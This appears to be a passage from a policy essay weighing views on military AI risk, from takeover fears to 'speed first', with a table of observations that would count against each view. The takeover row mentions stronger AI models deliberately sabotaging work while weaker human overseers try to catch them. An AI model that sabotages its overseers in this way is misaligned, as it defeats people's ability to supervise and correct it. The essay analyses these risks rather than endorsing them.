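Horowitz is closer to Christiano than to Hegseth on this question. Christiano doubts that companies and governments would notice trouble and respond properly, and Horowitz doubts that this White House will respect the checks his approach needs. But Horowitz thinks broken rules lead to bad strikes, lost trust and perhaps an avoidable crisis, while Christiano thinks humanity could lose its only chance to stop as a result of them.

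The record is mixed. GAO found AI projects whose requirements left out the Pentagon's own principles, and a coordinating council that had not met for months. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the June memorandum made assurance one of its main aims without directing any money to it. But a federal judge struck down much of the government's punishment of Anthropic, and no reporting on the Iran campaign describes software launching a strike by itself. Institutions seem to keep simple, visible rules, such as requiring a person to approve each strike, better than costly duties that nobody sees, such as monitoring a model after it enters service. This gives more reassurance that a machine won't start a war alone than that a person won't start one on a machine's bad advice.

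### What would count against each position

| Position | What it depends on most | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover (Christiano, Hinton) | Systems far beyond human ability arrive soon, and people can't supervise them | Weaker overseers keep catching stronger models' deliberate sabotage, even as the gap in ability grows |
| Flash war (Scharre) | Competition makes governments give software the authority to escalate | Rival drones meet in repeated crises, and both sides keep people in charge without losing ground |
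| Shared interest in safe tools (Probasco) | Companies' knowledge of their models' limits changes how operators use them | A company reports a dangerous fault, and the Pentagon keeps using the model unchanged |
| Accountable commanders (Horowitz) | Somebody enforces the rules | A grave error involving AI ends with nobody answering for it |
| Speed first (Hegseth) | Safeguards cost more than the failures they prevent | A model fielded in a hurry fails in battle, and commanders switch it off for longer than testing would have taken |

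A year without superintelligence would be weak evidence against Christiano, because he himself thinks it will probably not arrive in that time. An observer might start out equally inclined to believe him and a sceptic who gives it a one-in-a-hundred chance. After such a year, the observer should lower the probability that Christiano is the better forecaster from 50 per cent to about 40. The experiment on supervision in the table is therefore a better test than waiting a year to see whether superintelligence arrives.

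Evidence on the other positions may come sooner. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports a claim by insiders that the Pentagon's rush to use AI "almost started a war". Anonymous claims deserve caution, but if documents confirmed this one, both Hegseth's view of the risks and Probasco's confidence in the people using the tools would look much weaker. The nearest test of Horowitz's position is Minab, where a school was left on the target list. If the inquiry names the people who left it there and the Pentagon holds them responsible, accountability will have worked, though too late to protect the children.
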